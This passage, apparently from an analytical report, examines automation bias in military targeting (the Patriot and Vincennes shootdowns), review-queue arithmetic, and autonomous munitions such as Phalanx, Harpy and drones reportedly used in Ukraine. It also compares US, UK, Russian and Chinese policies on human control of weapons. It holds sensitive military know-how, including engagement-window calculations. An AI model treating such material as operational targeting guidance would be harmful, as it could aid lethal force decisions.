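Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say that they cannot prove it. Cadets scored higher on the index of AI background, yet in the adjusted comparison this index did not predict who followed wrong advice. Their general training in decisions, their motivation or their selection for the academy may matter instead. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public group hardly distinguished between them.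 The cadets' response is sensible if the description is honest, but in the experiment both kinds of adviser were right equally often. An officer with the same habit would therefore depend on whoever certified the software to describe it accurately.

The experiment had other limits. Cadets are not experienced officers, and comparing three features of an aircraft is much simpler than reviewing a target file. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little in between, but they did not survey the public again. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants in rounds without advice could not revise their answer. It also did not include a queue of targets or a superior who wanted a quick answer.

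Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier surveys that they cite asked American cadets and other military personnel about their attitudes to AI, which may not match what they would do when given a recommendation. The team lists non-commissioned officers and mid- or late-career officers as groups for future research.

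### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how an organisation can build over-reliance on machines into its procedures. Crews operating Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which signals an aircraft and reads the coded reply from its transponder. In their account, an error in an automated decision aid started a chain of human and machine failures, and the established practice of favouring the automatic settings then made the error more dangerous.

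That practice had an understandable purpose, since a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die. But it means the operators' psychology cannot be the whole explanation. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if senior people write standing procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those senior people are at fault. Training operators to be sceptical would achieve little if they were still under orders to favour the automatic setting.

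### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. All 290 people on board died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as a warning about algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification.

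The official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support that description. Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately but did not identify it as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that identification remained a matter for human judgement.

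The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator first labelled the aircraft "unknown–assumed enemy". Another operator then saw a transponder signal called Mode II, with a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Aegis recorded only Mode III signals from the aircraft. Airliners use Mode III, but military aircraft could use it too, so the signals did not prove that this was an airliner.

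The Mode II signal may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had to adjust the range setting on his IFF equipment by hand, and the inquiry concluded that he had left it at the airfield's range as the airliner flew away. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that the operator mistakenly matched the signal to the aircraft taking off. It adds that a sailor checked the published schedule and reported no civilian flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the flight was late.

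The crew's reports conflicted most clearly with the Aegis data on altitude. Aegis showed the airliner climbing throughout, reaching 13,500 feet when the first missile hit. In the last minute or so before the captain fired, one operator reported that it was descending towards the ship, and several others later remembered seeing it at about 7,800 feet. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed the report on without looking at the display in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and that data meant little to him.

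His testimony partly supports Kahn and colleagues' interpretation, since he preferred human reports to a correct display. But he did not look at the altitude and decide that the machine was wrong. A medical team suggested that the operator who reported the descent had unconsciously made his perception fit the attack he expected. The crew failed to use accurate data and also relied on a real IFF signal that probably came from another aircraft. Trusting the machine more would address only the first of these errors.

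Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that one piece of information would have settled the captain's decision, given the gunboats, the unanswered radio warnings and the lack of time. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the report might have been pivotal. The inquiry's finding of no culpable conduct deserves some caution because the armed forces were judging their own personnel. Its account of the altitude is more reliable because it comes from the ship's data tapes, which contradicted crew members' memories.

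The Patriot accidents show why a crew needs evidence from outside the machine. Even when the machine provides good evidence, a crew under stress may fail to use it, as happened on the *Vincennes*. The ship's large shared screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to look for it on smaller displays. Crowe recommended examining whether the large screens could show if an aircraft was climbing or descending.

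### What the workload allows

The crew of the *Vincennes* had about seven minutes between detecting the airliner and firing. Many people reviewing software recommendations could have less time. The US Army hopes to make 1,000 decisions an hour, and if 20 reviewers shared them, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If each decision took ten minutes, that rate would require 167 people working without a break.

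The 72 seconds assume that nobody is ever idle. Recommendations arrive irregularly, and time that a reviewer loses in a quiet minute is not available in a busy one. A simple queue shows the effect. Suppose that one reviewer can complete *C* reviews an hour on average, and that *A* recommendations arrive each hour. If arrivals are random and review times vary widely, the average time in minutes from a recommendation's arrival to the end of its review is

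T = 60 / (C − A)

The formula applies only while *A* is smaller than *C*. With a capacity of 60 reviews an hour, it gives these results.

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes |

In every row, the review itself takes one minute on average, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Increasing arrivals from 50 to 57 an hour, a rise of only 14 per cent, more than triples the delay. At 60 or more an hour, the backlog keeps growing. If arrivals were perfectly regular and every review took exactly one minute, no recommendation would have to wait, even at 57 an hour. Delays at a real headquarters might be shorter than the table shows in a steady period and longer at the start of an air campaign, when recommendations come in bursts.

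A busy officer has a strong reason to shorten reviews. If the average review takes 50 seconds instead of 60, capacity rises to 72 an hour, and at 57 arrivals an hour the average delay falls from 20 minutes to four. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones in 60 seconds but only 40 per cent in 50 seconds. They would then approve about 3.4 mistakes an hour instead of about 2.9. The commander will see the shorter queue the same day, but may not learn of the extra mistakes for months.

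### Remedies

The West Point results appear to favour training as a remedy, although they don't show which part of the cadets' education helped, if any did. The nine-country results suggest some caution about short introductory courses, because people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than those with none. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective measures made people question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding to follow could increase misplaced trust. This favours giving target reviewers practice on the system's actual errors, with feedback, over general lectures about AI. Bainbridge's argument suggests they should also regularly identify targets without the software.

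With staged disclosure, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's. An officer would look at the images of the truck, write down "launcher", "crane" or "unsure", and only then see the software's label. Both aircraft experiments used this order for every participant, so they cannot show how much it helps. Participants had already committed to an answer when they made their errors. An officer who sees the recommendation first has no earlier answer to defend, so the experiments could understate the error rate for software that displays its conclusion immediately.

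Staged disclosure is difficult when reviewers see only files that the software nominated, because they know the machine's answer before opening a file. A force could mix in objects that the software had rejected, for example ten for every 20 nominations. This would hide the answer and might also reveal targets that the software had missed, but at that ratio reviewers would have 50 percent more files to examine. Supervisors could also plant files with known errors and count how many the reviewers caught, as airport security services do with fake images of weapons. They would need a reliable way to keep a planted target from reaching a firing unit.

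A second reviewer, like a second automated check, helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 20 per cent of wrong recommendations independently, both will miss only 4 per cent. But if each also independently refuses 10 per cent of correct ones, and either can stop a strike, the pair will refuse 19 per cent of them. A second review also doubles the work. If two of the 20 reviewers had to examine each of the 1,000 recommendations, each reviewer would have 36 seconds per recommendation instead of 72.

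People who share information or expectations may make the same mistakes. Four crew members on the *Vincennes* said the airliner was descending, and Crowe noted that they might not have reached this conclusion independently. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, describes a similar error in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy movement, so he authorised the snipers and machine-gun team to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks software that flagged contradictions in his information might have changed the outcome.

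A second opinion must also reach the person who decides. On USS *Sides*, a frigate operating with the *Vincennes*, two crew members judged that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. They remembered telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. On the *Vincennes*, an officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labeled as an F-14.

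Reviewers also need protection when they refuse. A force could let a refusal stand unless a more senior officer overrules it in writing, and could require no more paperwork for refusing than for approving. Otherwise, the procedure makes approval the easier choice, as the automatic settings did for the Patriot crews.

Capping the number of recommendations shortens the queue without shortening reviews. If the software may send only 50 an hour instead of 57, the average delay falls from 20 minutes to six. The force can apply the cap by raising the software's threshold, which should also remove some weaker nominations. However, seven objects an hour then go unreviewed, and some may be real targets. A cap also does not guarantee careful work, because reviewers may use the time they gain for other duties.

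For fixed sites such as depots, a day's delay may do little harm, so a cap is easy to justify. The crew of a ship facing 20 incoming missiles cannot consider only ten of them. They may not have time to approve each shot, so they have to decide before the attack when the defence system may fire by itself.

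## Weapons that select and engage after activation

When a ship's crew lets its defence gun fire by itself, or a unit launches a drone to search for targets beyond radio range, people make their decisions before the weapon detects a target. They decide whether to activate it, what kind of thing it may attack, where and for how long, and what should make it stop, but nobody approves the individual strike.

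### What people decide beforehand

The target class has to be defined by features that sensors can measure. In an order to attack "mobile launchers", the target is defined by the images used to train a neural network, while "incoming missile" is defined by a range of speeds and courses. A crane truck can match the launcher pattern even though no officer meant to include it.

Limits on the search area can matter as much as the software's accuracy. Suppose a munition attacks the first object that matches its pattern, and it recognises 90 per cent of launchers but also mistakes 0.5 per cent of civilian trucks for launchers. In a district with two launchers and 400 civilian trucks, an average of 1.8 launchers and two trucks would trigger an attack, so the chance of hitting a truck first is close to a half. If the commander confines the same munition to a depot with the same two launchers and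 40 trucks, an average of only 0.2 trucks would trigger an attack, and the chance of hitting a truck first falls below one in ten.

A time limit can end the search before the commander's knowledge goes out of date. If the market opens at two o'clock, a munition that starts searching the road at noon with a half-hour limit will be gone before the crowd arrives, while one with a four-hour limit will still be searching. The munition might also stop if it leaves the permitted area, loses navigation or receives a recall signal. Designers also have to decide what it does if it finds no target, since it will come down somewhere with a live warhead unless it can return or disarm itself.

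Two naval accidents show the dangers of failing to activate a weapon in time and of activating it too early. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, and 37 sailors died. In 1996, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

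### Missile defence, search and terminal guidance

In its automatic mode, Phalanx fires by itself unless someone stops it. Aegis, which also controls longer-range missiles, gives the crew more settings. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four in his book *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM, the computer does progressively more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. Only Auto-Special lets Aegis fire without further permission. In that mode, it fires at anything that meets criteria the crew has entered, such as speed, height and course, unless the crew stops it. A human is therefore in the loop in Auto SM but on the loop in Auto-Special, although both modes have "Auto" in their names.

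A loitering munition flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives on it and explodes. The Israeli-made Harpy searches for the emissions of air-defence radars. Few civilian objects emit such signals, so the class of target is unusually clear, but the signal gives no information about who is near the radar. The related Harop can send video to an operator who chooses the target, so not every loitering munition has to select its own.

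Terminal guidance is the steering of a weapon in the last part of its flight. Small attack drones need it because jamming often cuts the radio link as they approach the target. The operator marks a vehicle on the video while the link still works. Software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even after the operator loses the video. The software has to locate the marked object but does not have to identify it as a launcher, a crane or a house, because the operator has already selected the target.

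The operator loses the power to call off the attack when the link drops. A drone that flies at 25 metres a second and loses its link 500 metres from the target flies for another 20 seconds, long enough for a bus to pull up. The software can also shift to a neighbouring vehicle if smoke hides the marked one. Software that can search for a similar vehicle after losing the first has begun to select targets. A buyer would need to ask about that feature, because "autonomous terminal guidance" could describe a drone with or without it.

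| | Automatic missile defence | Searching munition | Terminal guidance after link loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose | The firing criteria, and when to switch on | The class of target, area and duration | The particular target |
| The machine chooses | Which incoming object to fire at, and when | Which object to attack, and when | The path to the target |
| People can stop it | Yes, for a few seconds | Only if it has a working link | Not after the link fails |
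| Typical mistake | Firing at a friendly or civilian aircraft | Attacking a civilian object that fits the pattern | Following the wrong object |

Machine vision in Ukraine's war has mostly been used for terminal guidance. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of *New York Times* reporting, both sides have until now used it at scale only to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen. In 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno, who serves in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says his unit's drones lock onto targets, track them and steer themselves over the last metres, but do not select and strike targets without an operator.

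### The veto window

A person supervising an automatic defence can prevent a mistake only between the alert and the first shot. A missile that appears on a ship's radar 6 kilometres away will hit the ship in 20 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, and in 8.6 seconds at 700 metres a second.

The supervisor has less time than that. If the gun opens fire when the missile is *E* metres away, the time left for judgement is

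t = (D − E)/v − r

where *D* is the distance at detection, *v* the missile's speed, and *r* the time that the system needs to display an alert and the person needs to press the stop control. The table assumes that *E* is 1,500 metres and *r* is 3 seconds.

| Missile speed | Detection to impact | Detection to first shot | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 20 seconds | 15 seconds | 12 seconds |
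| 700 m/s | 8.6 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

In 3.4 seconds, a trained operator can read a label but cannot compare it with anything else. If four of the slower missiles arrive together, the operator has three seconds for each instead of 12. The crew of the *Vincennes* had about seven minutes and still misidentified an airliner. An operator with only seconds to decide is on the loop by definition, but the outcome will nearly always be the same as if the machine had acted alone.

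The operator also has good reason not to use the veto. If losing the ship would be 99 times worse than shooting at a false alarm, the rule for setting a detector's threshold makes firing the better choice whenever the probability of a missile is above 1 per cent. An operator with only seconds to decide will seldom be 99 per cent sure that the object is harmless.

Useful supervision has to happen earlier than the few seconds before a shot, when intervention is a last resort. The crew supervises the surroundings in which the gun may fire. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second is more than 13 minutes from the ship when it appears 200 kilometres away. In that time the crew can identify it, tighten the firing criteria or take the system out of automatic mode.

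Automatic defence at sea is easier to justify than an automatic search for targets over a populated area. Few civilian objects fly low and fast towards a warship, and the target is usually a missile with nobody on board. The crew, whose lives depend on the gun firing, are present and can see what else is nearby. These advantages shrink near a busy airport or when friendly aircraft are returning, as the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents showed.

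On a market road, civilian trucks resemble military ones, and a wrong attack kills whoever is inside, so firing wrongly does far more harm. There are also often more than a few seconds to decide. A launcher may stay for 20 minutes, long enough for a person to look at it if the drone could send a picture. Forces remove the person from the decision because of jamming or a shortage of operators, but they can sometimes solve those problems and keep human approval, for example by using a relay aircraft or a fibre-optic cable. Removing the operator is cheaper, however, and harder for an enemy to counter. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such battlefield incentives will completely displace targeting by humans.

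### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. He said Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. When they reached a set area, the drones switched to a "Terminator" mode, searching for targets and attacking whatever they found. Nobody had a link to them or could see their video, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

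The physical evidence comes from crews of piloted drones who inspected the area afterwards. Kokhanovskyy summed up what they saw as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". 24tv.ua points out that nobody has published footage of the attack or other direct proof. The claim that the quadcopters caused the deaths is therefore an inference from the bodies and wrecked truck found where the quadcopters had gone. Artillery or other drones could have left the same scene on an active front, though someone who was there may have had good reasons to rule this out. The account also lacks details of what each of the ten drones hit and how many hit nothing.

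Kokhanovskyy has a commercial motive to present the technology as proven. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step, and that he wants Ukraine to change its rules prohibiting fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. But admitting to such a test also carries some risk for him, and *New Scientist* named him as its source.

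Even if his account is accurate, it is little evidence of how well the drones could tell one thing from another. When a drone is instructed to attack anything in an area, civilians and friendly troops are safe only if they are outside it. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which follows a report by the technology site Ars Technica, notes the danger to both groups and adds that nobody knows how the quadcopters compared with human pilots. It is also unclear how such a drone would treat a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender.

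Kokhanovskyy's test may not have been the first attack of its kind. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a data link, against retreating fighters. The panel did not establish that a drone had killed anyone while operating autonomously.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone, a Molniya, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. In August the *New York Times* reported that an experimental AI system had guided it without an operator. According to Meduza, the newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas that struck the city.

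The investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that its software would then pick the exact point to hit, probably a propane tank. They found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage but no antennas. They say the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. Officials showed reporters two unexploded Molniya drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin. The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

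| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna | Nobody steered the drone by radio or could recall it | Whether it chose a target or flew to stored coordinates |
| Camera and computer | It could process images on board | Whether it used them to navigate, to recognise targets or both |
| Stored images of terrain | It could find its way without satellite signals | Whether it also selected a target |
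| Code that names types of object | Its makers meant it to recognise targets | Whether it did so on this flight |

The code is the strongest evidence of machine selection, but the public has only the experts' description of it. The computer proves little. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that the Jetson Orin is a general-purpose product that Nvidia does not sell in Russia but resellers offer. Another Russian drone, the V2U, uses one partly to compare its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. That article presents full autonomy as confirmed, while Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports only that the Ukrainian military and its investigators believe they can prove it.

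The drone also never reached the petrol station. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building, and Tu.no reports that it hit a wall and the debris killed the three civilians. If so, the immediate cause of the deaths was a navigation failure, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates with no target recognition could have killed the same people. The strike is not evidence that software selected these people as targets, though autonomy still mattered because an operator with a video link might have steered round the building or turned away.

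Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, calls the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. She has also cautioned that Russia's technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. Both statements are consistent with the Ukrainian account, in which people chose the petrol station as the target.

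It is unclear how common such drones are. Ukraine says Russia has tested them in Zaporizhzhia since May. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry described a recovered Molniya with a camera, no radio link and a different computer, the FlyCore FC-202. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports that Russia seems to use this version widely in the region. The different hardware could mean there are several versions. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is also testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

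### Whether setting limits is a targeting decision

Armed forces already make many targeting decisions by category. A NATO commander who approves the matrix for time-sensitive targets is deciding what kinds of target may be struck, and does so before anyone has seen a specific one. Ekelhof argues that people select targets throughout the targeting cycle. Defenders of autonomous weapons can say that a commander who sends a munition to search a closed depot for launchers has made the same kind of choice. If good intelligence shows that the depot contains nothing else of that size, the commander knows more about what the munition will hit than an officer who spends ten seconds approving an entry on a list. An artillery crew that shells a position cannot see each person there either, but people still chose that target.

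Opponents can answer that an officer who uses NATO's matrix to determine which targets qualify still looks at the actual target and decides, whereas nobody does this with a searching munition. Proportionality also depends on who is near the target at the time of the attack, and the commander cannot weigh the harm to people on a bus that has not yet arrived. On this view, the commander has permitted a range of possible attacks and left a sensor to select among them.

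The case for treating the limits a person sets on a weapon as a decision to attack is strong when those limits leave the weapon little to select and the facts are unlikely to change before it strikes. Phalanx used in open water meets both conditions, and a half-hour search of a closed depot might. A four-hour search of a market road meets neither, even though a person chose the target class, the area and the time. These conditions do not settle whether the law treats that person as having decided on each attack.

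The two Ukrainian cases differ in how much people decided, a difference that the phrase "fully autonomous" obscures. If the investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia, people decided to attack a city petrol station where civilians buy fuel and left the software to choose a point within it. In Kokhanovskyy's account, people chose only an area near the front, and the quadcopters chose what to attack inside it.

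## What military policy and international talks require of humans

The rules a commander works under partly determine whether it is enough for the commander only to set limits on a weapon. The United States holds that people must keep some judgement over the use of force, while Britain calls for some human involvement and Russia for some human control. None of their published positions requires a person to approve every strike.

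### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This wording is broad. American diplomats have explained in Geneva that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. Judgement is different from control, since a commander can exercise judgement when ordering an attack and have no influence over the weapon afterwards. "The use of force" covers more than the choice of a target, so a decision to send a weapon into an area may meet the requirement.

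The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. The Federation of American Scientists quoted it from the 2012 edition, and the 2023 edition barely changed it. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it, so Phalanx in its automatic mode qualifies. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile is still semi-autonomous if it loses its radio link after an operator marks the truck beside the market road, but it is autonomous if the commander sends it to look for any launcher on that road.

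The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to review and approve autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, in addition to the usual approvals, unless the weapon meets a specific exemption. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The official in charge of research joins them for the first, and the official in charge of acquisition joins them for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon can complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator if it can't.

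The exemptions cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, also only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, though not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

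Phalanx is therefore exempt, while a munition that searches a road for launchers needs the review but is not forbidden. Horowitz is right that the directive does not require a human in the loop. Such a requirement would leave the senior officials almost nothing to approve, because the weapons they review attack without anyone approving the strike. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in an article republished by NDTV, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice, but the directive does not guarantee it.

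The review also does not cover software that only recommends targets. Maven is not itself a weapon, so these officials would not review a change in how it ranks a school or a naval base.

### The doctrine and memorandum of 2026

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, has a new chapter on the future of targeting. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public. In it, the Joint Staff describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions" and expects a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

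These definitions are unusual. A human in the loop normally has to approve a strike but need not initiate anything. "Actions" is also vague, since it could mean moving a sensor, opening a target file or firing a missile. If it includes firing, the Joint Staff is describing a human on the loop. This reading is more likely because the Joint Staff also writes that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

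The doctrine also warns staffs against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but supplies none. Doctrine guides how staffs work and does not approve weapons, so the new chapter shows what the Joint Staff expects to be fielded but gives no one permission to field it.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit a policy of adopting AI faster. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

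The memorandum does not mention human judgement or a human in the loop. It refers to human oversight only to complain that America's competitors have little regard for it. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed". A system might meet that definition even if its supervisor could intervene only after seeing the result of a first strike, in time to prevent a second.

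The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, and therefore whether the phrase about human judgement has survived. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so part of the answer may stay secret. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published in December, describes plans for a new military command for drones and other uncrewed systems. It does not mention a new directive, but this is weak evidence either way because the article is about a different matter.

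Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the signing to ask what the update would contain. He credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, can be stopped and resist tampering, and he feared that a hurried revision would weaken these safeguards. He also argued on strategic grounds that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts American forces, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there, so an adversary would have a reason to provoke such an accident. He asked, too, about wrong recommendations from decision-support systems, which the directive's review does not cover.

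Suppliers can impose limits too. Anthropic, whose model reportedly ran inside Maven, fell out with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, the company insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better test results could answer the objection about reliability but would not remove the demand for a final human decision, which is stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09.

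The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Fudan University cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, that links this clause to the dispute. The government reasonably wants to avoid losing a tool during a war because a supplier objects. But the clause applies to systems already in use and does not oblige a company to sell its model for a purpose it rejects.

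### Britain, Russia and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote in its 2022 policy on military AI that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement could be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand. The phrase thus covers both an officer who watches each attack and one who has only chosen the area and the duration. "Involvement" is also a weaker word than "judgment", since a clerk who enters coordinates is involved without having to exercise judgment about the attack.

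UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that the defence minister Luke Pollard used the same phrase in a recent answer to Parliament and added that people must remain responsible and accountable. The policy may be changing, although Pollard's answer keeps the old wording. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, on the Russian regional site 72news.ru, reports in a single line that the *Financial Times* learned Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. The line doesn't say under what conditions, so it is a poor guide to what ministers might permit.

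At a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said that states should decide the forms and methods of that control for themselves (automatic transcript, United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia drone is correct, Russia could still describe that drone as under human control, because people programmed its destination.

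At the same meeting, China's delegate said little beyond supporting further rules reached by consensus. A position paper that China submitted to the talks in 2018 lists five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it acts without human intervention throughout its task, nobody can stop it, its effects are indiscriminate, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China proposed banning weapons with these characteristics and regulating others. A searching munition with a working recall signal would escape the ban, because somebody could stop it. China can therefore support a ban that would affect few existing weapons, if any. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted China among 40 countries that wanted new law, but "on use only", which would leave development unrestricted.

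Each of the four governments decides for itself how much human control is enough. The US directive goes further than the Russian position by specifying which officials must approve a weapon and what they must check, so Congress can ask whether they made those checks.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners wanted a standard that governments could not interpret so freely. In 2013, the British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty rule on weapon reviews, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It argued that almost nobody would accept a weapon under no human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The organisation therefore aimed the term at careless approval as well as autonomous weapons.

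Article 36 later listed what such control needs: predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to judge and intervene in time, and accountability. In a statement to the Geneva talks in March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, called the user's functional understanding of a system a key component. Neither the list nor the statement specifies how much of each element is needed.

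The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018. The first, tracking, requires the whole system of people, machines and procedures to respond to the human reasons relevant in the circumstances. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible.

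For the launcher beside the road, the relevant reasons include whether the truck is a launcher, whether it is about to fire, who is nearby and whether its crew is surrendering. Tracking fails if one of these facts changes and the weapon acts as before. If a bus stops beside the truck, a drone crew that is still watching can hold fire, but a munition that only matches the outlines of launchers will dive anyway. Software that detects buses would fix this failure, but the munition might still attack the launcher's crew as they surrender.

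Tracing can fail even when everyone does their own job. An engineer alone may know that the munition sometimes mistakes cranes for launchers, and the commander alone may know that there is a market up the road. Unless one of them tells the other, nobody understands what the munition may do on that road.

| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves the strike in ten seconds from a label and a score | Weak, because the officer will not notice a bus or an outdated picture | Fails unless the officer, or someone else in the chain, knows how the software goes wrong |
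| A munition searches a closed depot for half an hour | Fairly good, because little that matters is likely to change there in that time | Holds if the commander knows both the depot and the test results |
| A munition searches the market road for four hours | Fails once villagers arrive whom the software ignores | Holds only if someone understood that risk before the launch |

A munition with nobody in the loop can thus be under more meaningful control than a strike that an officer has approved. The two conditions are therefore useful for finding weak points in a system but hard to write into a treaty, because an inspector can see whether a weapon waits for approval but not what a commander understood. People also disagree about how many bystander deaths destroying a launcher would justify, so testers cannot fully check whether a system responds to the relevant reasons in the right way. Diplomats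 have mostly turned to measures that are easier to check, such as limits on area and time.

### The text that experts agreed in Geneva

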